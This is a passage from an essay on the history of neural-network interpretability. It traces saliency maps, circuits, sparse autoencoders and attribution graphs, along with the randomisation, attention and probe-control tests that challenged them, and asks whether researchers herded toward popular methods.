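In 2012 a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and other groups quickly adopted the design. A year later Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps. Few people had tried to explain networks of this size, so the maps had no established method to replace. They also took little extra work, since anyone with a trained classifier could make one without collecting more labels.

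Simonyan and colleagues noted that a 2010 paper had already used a technique similar to theirs on Bayesian classifiers. They also showed that the deconvolutional network, a rival method for visualizing convolutional networks, did nearly the same calculation as their own method.

Their evidence consisted mostly of the maps themselves, but they also tested whether a map could find an object. For the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, they turned each map into a box around the object and made five guesses per picture. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner had an error rate of 29.9%, but had trained on the objects' positions. The maps did better than the Oxford group's 2012 entry, which had also trained on positions and had an error rate of 50.0%.

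The maps often highlighted the object, but that doesn't show that the network used those pixels. A map that highlights the junco would do well in the challenge even if the network had recognised the bird by the branch under it.

Selvaraju and colleagues relied partly on the same kind of test. The main competing method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), worked only on networks of a particular design. Anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it, which in one case raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM worked without these changes. With one guess per picture, its localisation error was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for the Oxford maps, although CAM was slightly ahead with five guesses.

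Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of a photograph one at a time and measured how far the class score fell. This slow procedure directly measures which regions matter, and Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with far less computation. In another experiment, untrained people used a sharpened version of the Grad-CAM maps to pick the better of two networks, even when both had given the same answers. These results, along with the code and online demonstration the team released, gave practitioners in 2016 decent reasons to try the method.

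Sundararajan and colleagues had looked for a better test, but none they could think of separated the map's errors from the network's, so they chose a method by its axioms instead. If someone alters the pixels that a map marks as important and the score drops, the map may be right, or the score may have dropped only because the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on. If someone checks whether the map falls inside a box around the object, a good map can fail because the network used relevant surroundings, such as the leaf under a cabbage butterfly.

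Saliency maps spread because a new kind of network had arrived and the maps took little computation and were easy to look at. No older method had failed, and the first maps had little theory behind them. The evidence lacked a check on whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. When Adebayo and colleagues ran one in 2018, several popular methods failed it. The check needed little more than a copy of the network with scrambled weights, so researchers could have run it during the nearly five years when others were still taking up saliency maps. This delay is one of the signs of herding, but it is also consistent with ordinary oversight, because each group built its own method and ran its own tests instead of adopting the previous group's.

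### Neurons and the coinage of "mechanistic interpretability"

Work on neurons developed alongside saliency maps. The 2013 Oxford paper contained both the gradient map and the synthetic image that maximises a score, and the second technique dated from 2009. *Feature Visualization*, published in the online journal Distill, lists ten predecessors, many of them notable for a new way of suppressing noise. One of the ten was DeepDream, a 2015 program whose hallucinatory pictures caused a lot of excitement.

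By the time the pictures were good, researchers already had reasons to doubt that single neurons were the right things to picture. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful as individual ones. In 2017, the Network Dissection project by Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that individual neurons were interpretable more often than random combinations. *Feature Visualization* was broadly consistent with both results, reporting that random combinations often looked interpretable, but less often than individual neurons. It also concedes that nobody had much idea how to choose a meaningful combination.

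At this stage, work on neurons complemented saliency maps. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), another Distill article, describes feature visualisation and attribution (the broader name for saliency methods) as isolated threads of research and explores interfaces that combine them.

The break came in March 2020, when the team Olah had started at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of articles in Distill. Olah and colleagues opened it with three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights join them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They admitted that researchers disagreed about whether meaningful features exist.

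Their evidence was better than anything in the saliency papers, at least for one family of neurons. They gave seven arguments that curve detectors detect curves. In one test, they drew artificial curves at many angles and found that each neuron responded only near its own angle. When they rotated a photograph, one detector responded less and less as the next became active. They also showed that later neurons used the detectors' output to recognize circles and spirals. Several of these tests took much more work for more complicated features, such as dog heads.

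InceptionV1, the network the team studied, had been among the best in 2015 but was obsolete by 2020. It has about 10,000 neurons, and the team had spent thousands of hours looking at them. They contributed labour and the conviction that it would be worthwhile; the work had not suddenly become easier. The Brendel Group's *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* later described an experiment in which feature visualisation did worse than expected. People who saw the synthetic images were little better at predicting what would change a neuron's activation than people in the comparison conditions.

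Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to win over people whom saliency maps had put off. In posts quoted in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain saying that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such sceptics to see that circuits were different and take another look at interpretability. They had some reason to be sceptical, and *Mechanistic?* lists seven papers from 2016 to 2020 that criticised saliency methods.

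Olah gave the technical reason in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), saying that even a sound saliency map would not reveal the algorithm behind an answer. The first Circuits article used the word "mechanistic" for the way weights implement neurons. The first explicit definition followed in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

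The failure of saliency maps mattered a great deal to Olah's team, and the new theory gave them another approach to pursue. But most researchers kept working on saliency. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, interpretability in machine learning still mostly meant saliency in 2020, and people went on designing saliency methods that would pass the new checks. Under Kitcher's model, a small team should work hard on an unpopular method, as Olah's did, so it is hard to call that team's choice herding.

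### Two communities with one subject

Meanwhile, researchers who worked on language had built their own interpretability field. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who tell its history, belong to that community. Their evidence for the later quarrel includes a collection of irritated social media posts and is harder to check than the dates of the papers.

In 2013 a program called word2vec turned words into vectors whose arithmetic seemed to carry meaning, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". By 2017 critics had shown that some attractive properties of these vectors were unrelated to how well models performed, and that word frequency shaped the geometry more than meaning did. Attention maps became popular after 2015, and researchers questioned them in a series of papers in 2019. Researchers began training probes on language models in 2016, and within about two years others found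 that many probes appeared to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. From 2017, several groups found individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and often checked them by intervening on the network. Polysemantic neurons then caused the same trouble as they had in vision models.

Language researchers had fashions too, and each met published criticism within a few years. They seldom dropped a method altogether. After critics challenged probes, for example, researchers added controls and restricted what a probe could learn. This looks more like learning from evidence than like a cascade.

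The field had a workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at the main computational linguistics conference from 2020, but other machine learning researchers took little notice. In the proceedings of ICML 2020, a leading general conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. That helps explain why a term coined to contrast circuits with saliency maps made sense to Olah's colleagues, even though looking inside the network was already normal among people who studied language models.

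GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, drew many researchers from vision to language, including the circuits researchers who had moved to Anthropic. Their new series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, began in December 2021 and published its report on induction heads in March 2022 (Wiegreffe, 2024). An induction head is part of an attention mechanism that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds what followed the previous "A", which helps the model predict "B". Language researchers had already described single attention heads that behaved predictably. The new work explained how pairs of heads work together, and Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it also excited the older community of language researchers.

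But the two communities hardly read each other's work. Many newcomers had come from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, because they worried that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up AI. Their popular guides to language model research often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Many language researchers didn't know the forums existed.

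As a result, researchers rediscovered existing methods. One was activation patching, in which a researcher takes an activation from one input, inserts it while the model processes another, and observes how the output changes. Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks in 2020, but a widely read 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the new community, credited it to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues. The guide classed patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper it credited. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year to "reinvent probing again".

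Rediscovery wastes effort, but it is useful evidence about herding. When two communities that don't read each other's work both arrive at neurons, probes and interventions, they probably do so because of the problem itself rather than by copying each other. The independence was only partial, however, since both drew on the same general machine learning literature.

The split did more damage to criticism. By 2019 language researchers had learned that a probe's result means little without a baseline, and that a readable pattern may play no part in what the model does. They had published this evidence, but public evidence can break a cascade only if it reaches the people choosing a method, and a newcomer who began reading in 2021 was unlikely to see it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the objections to probes also apply to SAEs, including the lack of causal grounding.

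As the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread, its meaning widened. By 2024 it could mean a search for causal mechanisms, any inspection of a model's insides, the work of one social network, or the whole field. It even covered gradient-based attribution, which had come back as a quick approximation to patching and was related to the method Olah had coined the term to exclude.

### Superposition and the turn to dictionaries

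In 2020 Olah and colleagues mentioned two possible ways to deal with polysemantic neurons. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network into purer features, or they could train networks that didn't have the problem. Anthropic's team tried the second way in 2022 with SoLU, a new activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, but later concluded that it wasn't the right approach.

"Toy Models of Superposition" came out the same year and gave researchers a reason to try the first way. It proved that superposition can happen in a very small network, though it did not prove that superposition explains the neurons of a large one. Still, a tool for applying the theory already existed. Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that if features are sparse and share dimensions, dictionary learning is the well-established technique for extracting them.

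In autumn 2023 two groups reported that sparse dictionaries worked. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model and found latents for Arabic script, Hebrew script and base64, a way of writing data as text. They found similar latents when they trained a second model and gave it its own dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues got very similar results on other small models. Olah, who had half expected the programme to end with an explanation of why the problem was intractable, now thought much of the risk was behind them.

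Neither group had simply followed the other, so their two successes are stronger evidence than one would be. Olah also took the readable latents as support for superposition itself. That inference is weaker because it holds only if dictionary learning would not produce readable latents from almost any activations, a question that later controlled tests examined. The groups did not stay independent for long, and by April 2024 Hoagy Cunningham was co-writing Anthropic's research updates.

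In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and colleagues estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Anthropic's team filled 17 of them, and it had hired ten people in 2023. Because about a third of the field worked on one team, the method that team chose accounted for a large share of the field's work, even if nobody else adopted it.

Others did follow, including Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which published an update in early 2024 in a format borrowed from Anthropic. The team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on SAEs. But it tested Anthropic's advice for itself. Anthropic had proposed a training trick called ghost grads for reviving latents that never activate. DeepMind's researchers found that it did worse than the older remedy, and modified it until it did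 about as well. They also tried some of the other improvements that Anthropic had suggested in February, and adopted one. By April Anthropic had stopped using ghost grads as well.

This is mixed evidence on whether followers check a method before building on it. DeepMind's team checked the details of training carefully, but their update includes only a small steering experiment on the larger question of whether SAEs were more useful than simpler tools. In that experiment, vectors built from SAE latents did better in some cases and caused difficulties in others.

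Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had no gold standard for a good dictionary. They used the training loss as a proxy but warned that it might stop tracking usefulness as dictionaries grew. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, ran a preliminary test of whether a model uses the latents. Removing a latent or doubling its strength disturbed the model's predictions more than other changes of similar size did. His colleague Tom Henighan wrote that the superposition hypothesis might well be false, and compared it to caloric, the imaginary fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. A wrong theory can still be useful, as it was for Sadi Carnot, who worked out the principles of heat engines while believing in caloric.

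Olah defended the same attitude, arguing that it helps society to have people "almost irrationally dedicated" to a hypothesis, since most hypotheses fail and morale is hard to keep up. Zollman's simulations with stubborn researchers support this. But Olah added the condition that different people should be dedicated to different things. If most people in a field are stubborn about the same hypothesis, the field has the drawbacks of stubbornness without the benefit of variety.

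### Golden Gate Claude and the summer of 2024

In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The largest had 34 million latents, though only about 12 million ever became active. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers artificially raised its activation, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every answer. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, which it called Golden Gate Claude.

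The demonstration was very good. Anyone could try it without knowing what an autoencoder was, and it used the kind of model people were using every day. It also went beyond showing the text that most strongly activated a latent, because changing the latent changed what the model wrote. But it was weak evidence that SAEs were the best way to steer a model. A user can make a chatbot talk about a bridge by asking it to, and the researchers didn't compare SAE steering with a plain instruction or with other ways of finding a direction.

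OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* followed in June. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4. Without special measures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments "died", or stopped activating altogether. Two changes to the training procedure reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

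Gao and colleagues also showed how much a result can depend on the measure. Researchers commonly replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance survived, with 0% defined as the performance when the activations are replaced with zeros. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on that scale. But replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much computing it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when it runs on the reconstruction, and found that it was about 10% of what GPT-4 had needed. By this measure, the SAE lost much of the model's capability.

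They also tested whether the latents were useful. For each of 61 properties, such as the sentiment or language of a text, they looked for the single latent that best predicted it. That latent usually predicted the property better than the best single dimension of the model's activations, but this is a fairly weak baseline because an ordinary probe can combine all the dimensions. In August, Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so other researchers did not have to train their own.

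That year, Saphra and Wiegreffe described a "flurry" of work in response to Anthropic's first SAE paper and cited eleven examples. Most of them made SAEs bigger, trained them better or applied them to new models or components. The main result of one, by Aleksandar Makelov, was a comparison of SAE latents with supervised features on a steering task. The eleven examples are not a complete count, but they suggest that more of this work extended SAEs than compared them with other methods.

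The timing limits how much of the move to SAEs Golden Gate Claude can explain. DeepMind's team was already working mainly on SAEs, and OpenAI could hardly have trained a 16-million-latent SAE in the few weeks after the demonstration. The large laboratories committed to SAEs because of the theory, the 2023 results and the known problems with neurons. A researcher who knew this evidence but nothing about colleagues' plans could reasonably have chosen SAEs in early 2024.

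The demonstration probably mattered more to everyone else, including students and people outside the big laboratories. They joined after seeing a well-known model altered to keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and before anyone had published a broad comparison with simpler methods. The earlier evidence justified a serious attempt by several groups, but not treating dictionaries as the only approach worth trying. This part of the record looks most like herding.

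### The sparse methods that few people noticed

Most of the technique behind SAEs was old. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs by minimising almost the same loss as an SAE. The entries resembled the edge detectors in the visual cortex. Ten years later, engineers had K-SVD, an algorithm that alternates between improving the dictionary and choosing a few entries for each input.

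Such methods have to search for the right entries afresh for every input, which is slow. An SAE's encoder estimates them in one step, which makes training on billions of activation vectors practical, but the estimates can be less accurate than a search. In one experiment, Google DeepMind's team discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and computed the strengths afresh for each input, so that they could judge the dictionaries separately. They found that SAEs trained to use more latents at a time had learned better dictionaries, even when the team allowed only a few latents per input.

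Sparse autoencoders were not new either. Andrew Ng described one in course notes in 2011. In 2013 Makhzani and Frey published the version that keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, which Gao and colleagues revived for GPT-4 in 2024. In 2017 Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder called SPINE on word vectors to try to make them readable. Saphra and Wiegreffe list six more papers on sparse representations by language researchers between 2018 and 2023, but none of this work led many other researchers to take up the method.

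The choice of model may explain part of this. SPINE worked on vectors that assign each word a fixed meaning, which transformers were about to make outdated. But in 2021 Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and their work also drew little attention. By 2023 Anthropic had a theory that explained why a dictionary should exist, a large team and an audience that followed its work closely. Because these advantages arrived together, we can't separate their effects using the record.

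The pattern also holds for the earlier methods. Researchers had used gradients to explain classifiers before 2013, and they had made synthetic images for neurons eight years before the Distill article. Each technique became popular only after somebody applied it to a network that people cared about and produced something worth looking at. This suggests that researchers don't simply take up the best available idea, but they aren't quite herding either. An explanation of GPT-4 is worth more than an explanation of a word vector, so a change in the models is a good reason to revisit an old tool.

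### Transcoders and attribution graphs, March 2025

Anthropic's researchers saw one limitation of SAEs before most people had adopted them. In the April 2024 updates, a month before Golden Gate Claude, Olah and three colleagues pointed out that ordinary dictionary learning ignores what a latent does to the output. They tried adding terms to the loss so that each input would affect the output through only a few latents. In a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as those from ordinary dictionary learning, and the researchers set the idea aside for the time being.

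The same updates discuss a paper by Marks and colleagues that linked SAE latents from different layers of a 70-million-parameter model into circuits. Removing a few latents from a circuit could destroy the model's ability to do a task. But whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct had to go into extra nodes that nobody could interpret. Anthropic's reviewers observed that an SAE with no latents would give a very simple circuit made entirely of these nodes.

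Transcoders, which Dunefsky and colleagues applied to circuits in mid-2024, imitate a step of the model's computation, so researchers could use them to connect layers more directly. In March 2025 Anthropic's team used a version of them to build attribution graphs. For a single prompt, the team recorded which transcoder latents were active, calculated how much each contributed to later latents and to the answer, and removed the weak links. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from latents about Dallas to latents about Texas and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

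This change came about mainly because the old method was known to fall short of the aim that Olah and colleagues had set out in 2020, which was to read algorithms out of a network. It involved no new theory, kept superposition and the sparse dictionary, and used much the same models. The striking demonstrations came after the team had chosen its direction. The team calculated the links with gradients, which the first saliency maps were also built from.

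In the same week, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was shifting most of its attention away from SAEs after disappointing results on practical tasks. Both laboratories had been improving SAEs for more than a year, and the other one was now using a rebuilt version to trace circuits.

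## Controlled tests of saliency maps, attention maps and probes

A saliency map should depend on the network it explains. If someone replaces all the weights of a trained bird classifier with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise birds, so its saliency map for "bird" should change. Adebayo and colleagues built a test on this idea in 2018. In 2019, language-processing researchers ran comparable tests on attention maps and probes.

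### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The main experiment used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 steps, working from the output layer back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. They also randomised individual layers while keeping the trained weights in the others.

The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, where a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. The network trained on shuffled labels memorised them, getting more than 95% right, but did no better than guessing on new images. If a map looks the same for both networks, it can't be showing how images relate to their labels. The paper reports results for small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

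They compared the maps before and after in three ways: by the rank correlation between pixels, calculated once with signed attributions and once with absolute values; by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch; and by the directions of the edges in the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared real gradient maps for 50 images with random noise, and all the scores were close to zero.

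Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives much cleaner pictures. On Inception v3, its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heat map, also failed.

Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, had helped untrained people pick the better of two networks in 2016. The two results are compatible because those networks differed in design as well as in their weights, and a map that ignores the weights can still reflect the design.

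Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the map for the junco photograph, a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is, and a viewer would have trouble telling that the network had been randomized.

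The guided methods' maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explained why with a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at any pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform patch of sky, they are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same value. Along an outline, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the outline appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Viewers expect the bird's outline to matter, so they easily take its appearance in the map as confirmation that it does.

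"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays. The maps made before and after randomising all the network's weights were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used them to tell whether the network had learned anything.

Some of this evidence was available by 2016, when Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that several methods in this family produce much the same picture whichever neuron they are meant to explain. Researchers who adopted guided backpropagation after that could have known about the problem, though only Adebayo's group turned it into a test that anyone could run on any method.

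### What the replies changed

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, answered in 2018 that their method passes if the attributions keep their signs, which agrees with the signed correlations above. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues then measured how much multiplying by the input matters in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). Without that multiplication, integrated gradients maps on Inception looked random from the third step of randomisation, and their structural similarity to the original map was about half that of the full version.

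The problem largely disappeared on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With or without the multiplication, the typical similarity between maps before and after randomisation was close to zero. A word enters BERT as a long vector with no visible pattern, and when the method adds up the attributions over that vector, positive and negative values tend to cancel. The experiments averaged over only ten examples, but they show that a result from photographs doesn't automatically apply to language models.

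*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes a more basic objection, that the choice of task can confound the comparison between trained and random networks. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a black background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. The similarity between the two maps is then not evidence against the method.

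They therefore built tasks in which training should change which parts of an image the network relies on. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say whether half was missing. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained and only the espresso after training, so it did as well on this test as plain gradients.

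This shows that guided backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the weights. It doesn't help much in the ordinary case, where a user has a photograph of one centred object, because those are the conditions of the original test. Yona and Greenfeld also use example maps as evidence, although the 2018 paper had given good reasons not to rely on judging maps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a discrepancy. They blurred the patches that each map rated most important and measured how far the network's score fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, although it had done worse under randomisation. They traced part of the discrepancy to SSIM. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the index multiplies a term for average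 brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they get some of their good score for the noise.

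The other part comes from randomising the top layers first. The lower layers are still intact, and their most active neurons tend to dominate the output even when the weights above are random. For example, suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the active group a positive total. Binder and colleagues prove that the quiet group then outweighs it at most about 3% of the time. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may barely change the output, in which case an accurate map should barely change either. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can be used to pass or fail a method, but not to rank the methods that pass.

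In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weight-randomization test with two new versions. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes much of the gradient noise. The gap in similarity between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second replaces the comparison with the relative increase in the map's entropy, a measure of how disordered its values are, after all the weights are randomized.

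The second version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order. No method came first on every task, and a map of random numbers, included as a control, did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests from 0 to 1. In all 16 comparisons, at least one repaired version scored higher than the original, often only slightly, but none scored above 0.74.

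Most of these replies came from people with a stake in the outcome. Binder and four co-authors had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of guided backpropagation that also scored badly under randomisation, and one of them, Sebastian Lapuschkin, also worked on the 2024 paper. Their stake doesn't make their theorems wrong, but it does mean that some methods' results were checked more than others', because inventors have the strongest motive to check a bad result for their own method.

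No one who replied disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The warning about appearances also holds up, since a network that has learned nothing can still yield a convincing picture. But the ranking of methods does not hold up. Hedström and colleagues found that every method's maps changed to some degree under randomisation, so all of them pass a lenient yes-or-no test, which therefore can't help anyone choose between them.

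### Attention weights

Attention maps went through a similar but much faster dispute in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs with an added attention step. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state. They used ten datasets, including film reviews, hospital discharge notes and questions about news articles.

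If attention shows which words mattered, it should agree with other measures of importance. "Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with gradients, using a correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For LSTMs, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. The likely reason for the difference is that an LSTM's state at one word already contains information about the others, so a large weight at the position of "waste" may also reflect other words in the text.

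Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights by hand. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but they found other weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the prediction the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different from the originals as their measure allowed, yet changed the output by no more than 0.01 on classification tasks. The clearest exception was patients whom the network identified as diabetic. Those predictions depend on a few words in the notes, and moving attention away from those words changed the output.

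Six months later, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them. A film review of average length has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to keep only one output unchanged. It is unsurprising that a solution exists, and it may not be one that any trained network would produce.

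Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by forcing the attention weights to be equal and retraining. On a news-sorting task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If attention contributes almost nothing to performance on a task, being able to shuffle the weights freely on that task is not evidence about attention in general.

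They then gave the attention weights from a trained LSTM to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help another network.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
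| Taken from the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The last row comes from a fairer version of the original attack, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second LSTM to make the same predictions with different attention. Some of these second LSTMs predicted as well as the original. But their attention differed from the original's less than the weights adjusted separately for each text did, and on three of the four tasks it was a poor guide for the simple network.

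Attention weights carry information about which words are useful, but a network can often reach the same answer with other weights, so a heat map of attention is not the only possible explanation of the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes what the network did. The case against the faithfulness of attention is weaker on some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained adversary could not produce different attention in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

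This exchange moved quickly in large part because Jain and Wallace published their code. Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the results before criticising them, and each pair thanked the other for comments. Researchers who adopt a method rarely test it this thoroughly before building on it.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. By 2019 researchers had trained probes that recovered parts of speech from language models with about 97% accuracy, and took this as evidence that the models represent grammar. But a probe is a trained classifier, so if a vector identifies the word as "walk", the probe can learn that "walk" is usually a verb.

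Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by this kind of memorisation. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probe to predict those tags. No language model could have learned the random tags from text, so the probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with each word. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random task *selectivity*.

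Their main experiments used the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word in a sentence into a vector:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

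The large probe with a hidden layer scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real grammar, but it also learned almost all of the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way to restrict such probes, made little difference, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units helped a lot and barely reduced accuracy on real grammar.

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Earlier work had found that ELMo's first layer is better than its second for predicting parts of speech, and the linear probe is indeed more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network, which used ELMo's word vectors with random weights in the layers above. The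 larger probe reached 97.1% accuracy on this network, slightly more than the 97.0% it reached on the trained second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added no information about parts of speech to that layer, but the probe's selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and only 1.6 on the random network, which suggests that it had.

Control tasks rely on a weak assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets the answer from the language model through a learned prompt. This probe scored 74% on the random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A language model's vectors may contain enough information about word identity to make the random task easy for almost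 any probe.

In all three episodes, researchers had credited the trained network with results that had another source. The outline of the bird came partly from the photograph, the LSTM's later layers could compensate for different attention weights, and the probe had memorised the vocabulary. Each time, a comparison with a randomised or simplified version was enough to reveal this, without new mathematics or unusual amounts of computing.

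### What later researchers adopted

The randomisation test became standard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, teaches it and calls guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists both versions of the test among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. Control tasks also remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by giving each word in its data a random part of speech, much as Hewitt and Liang did in 2019.

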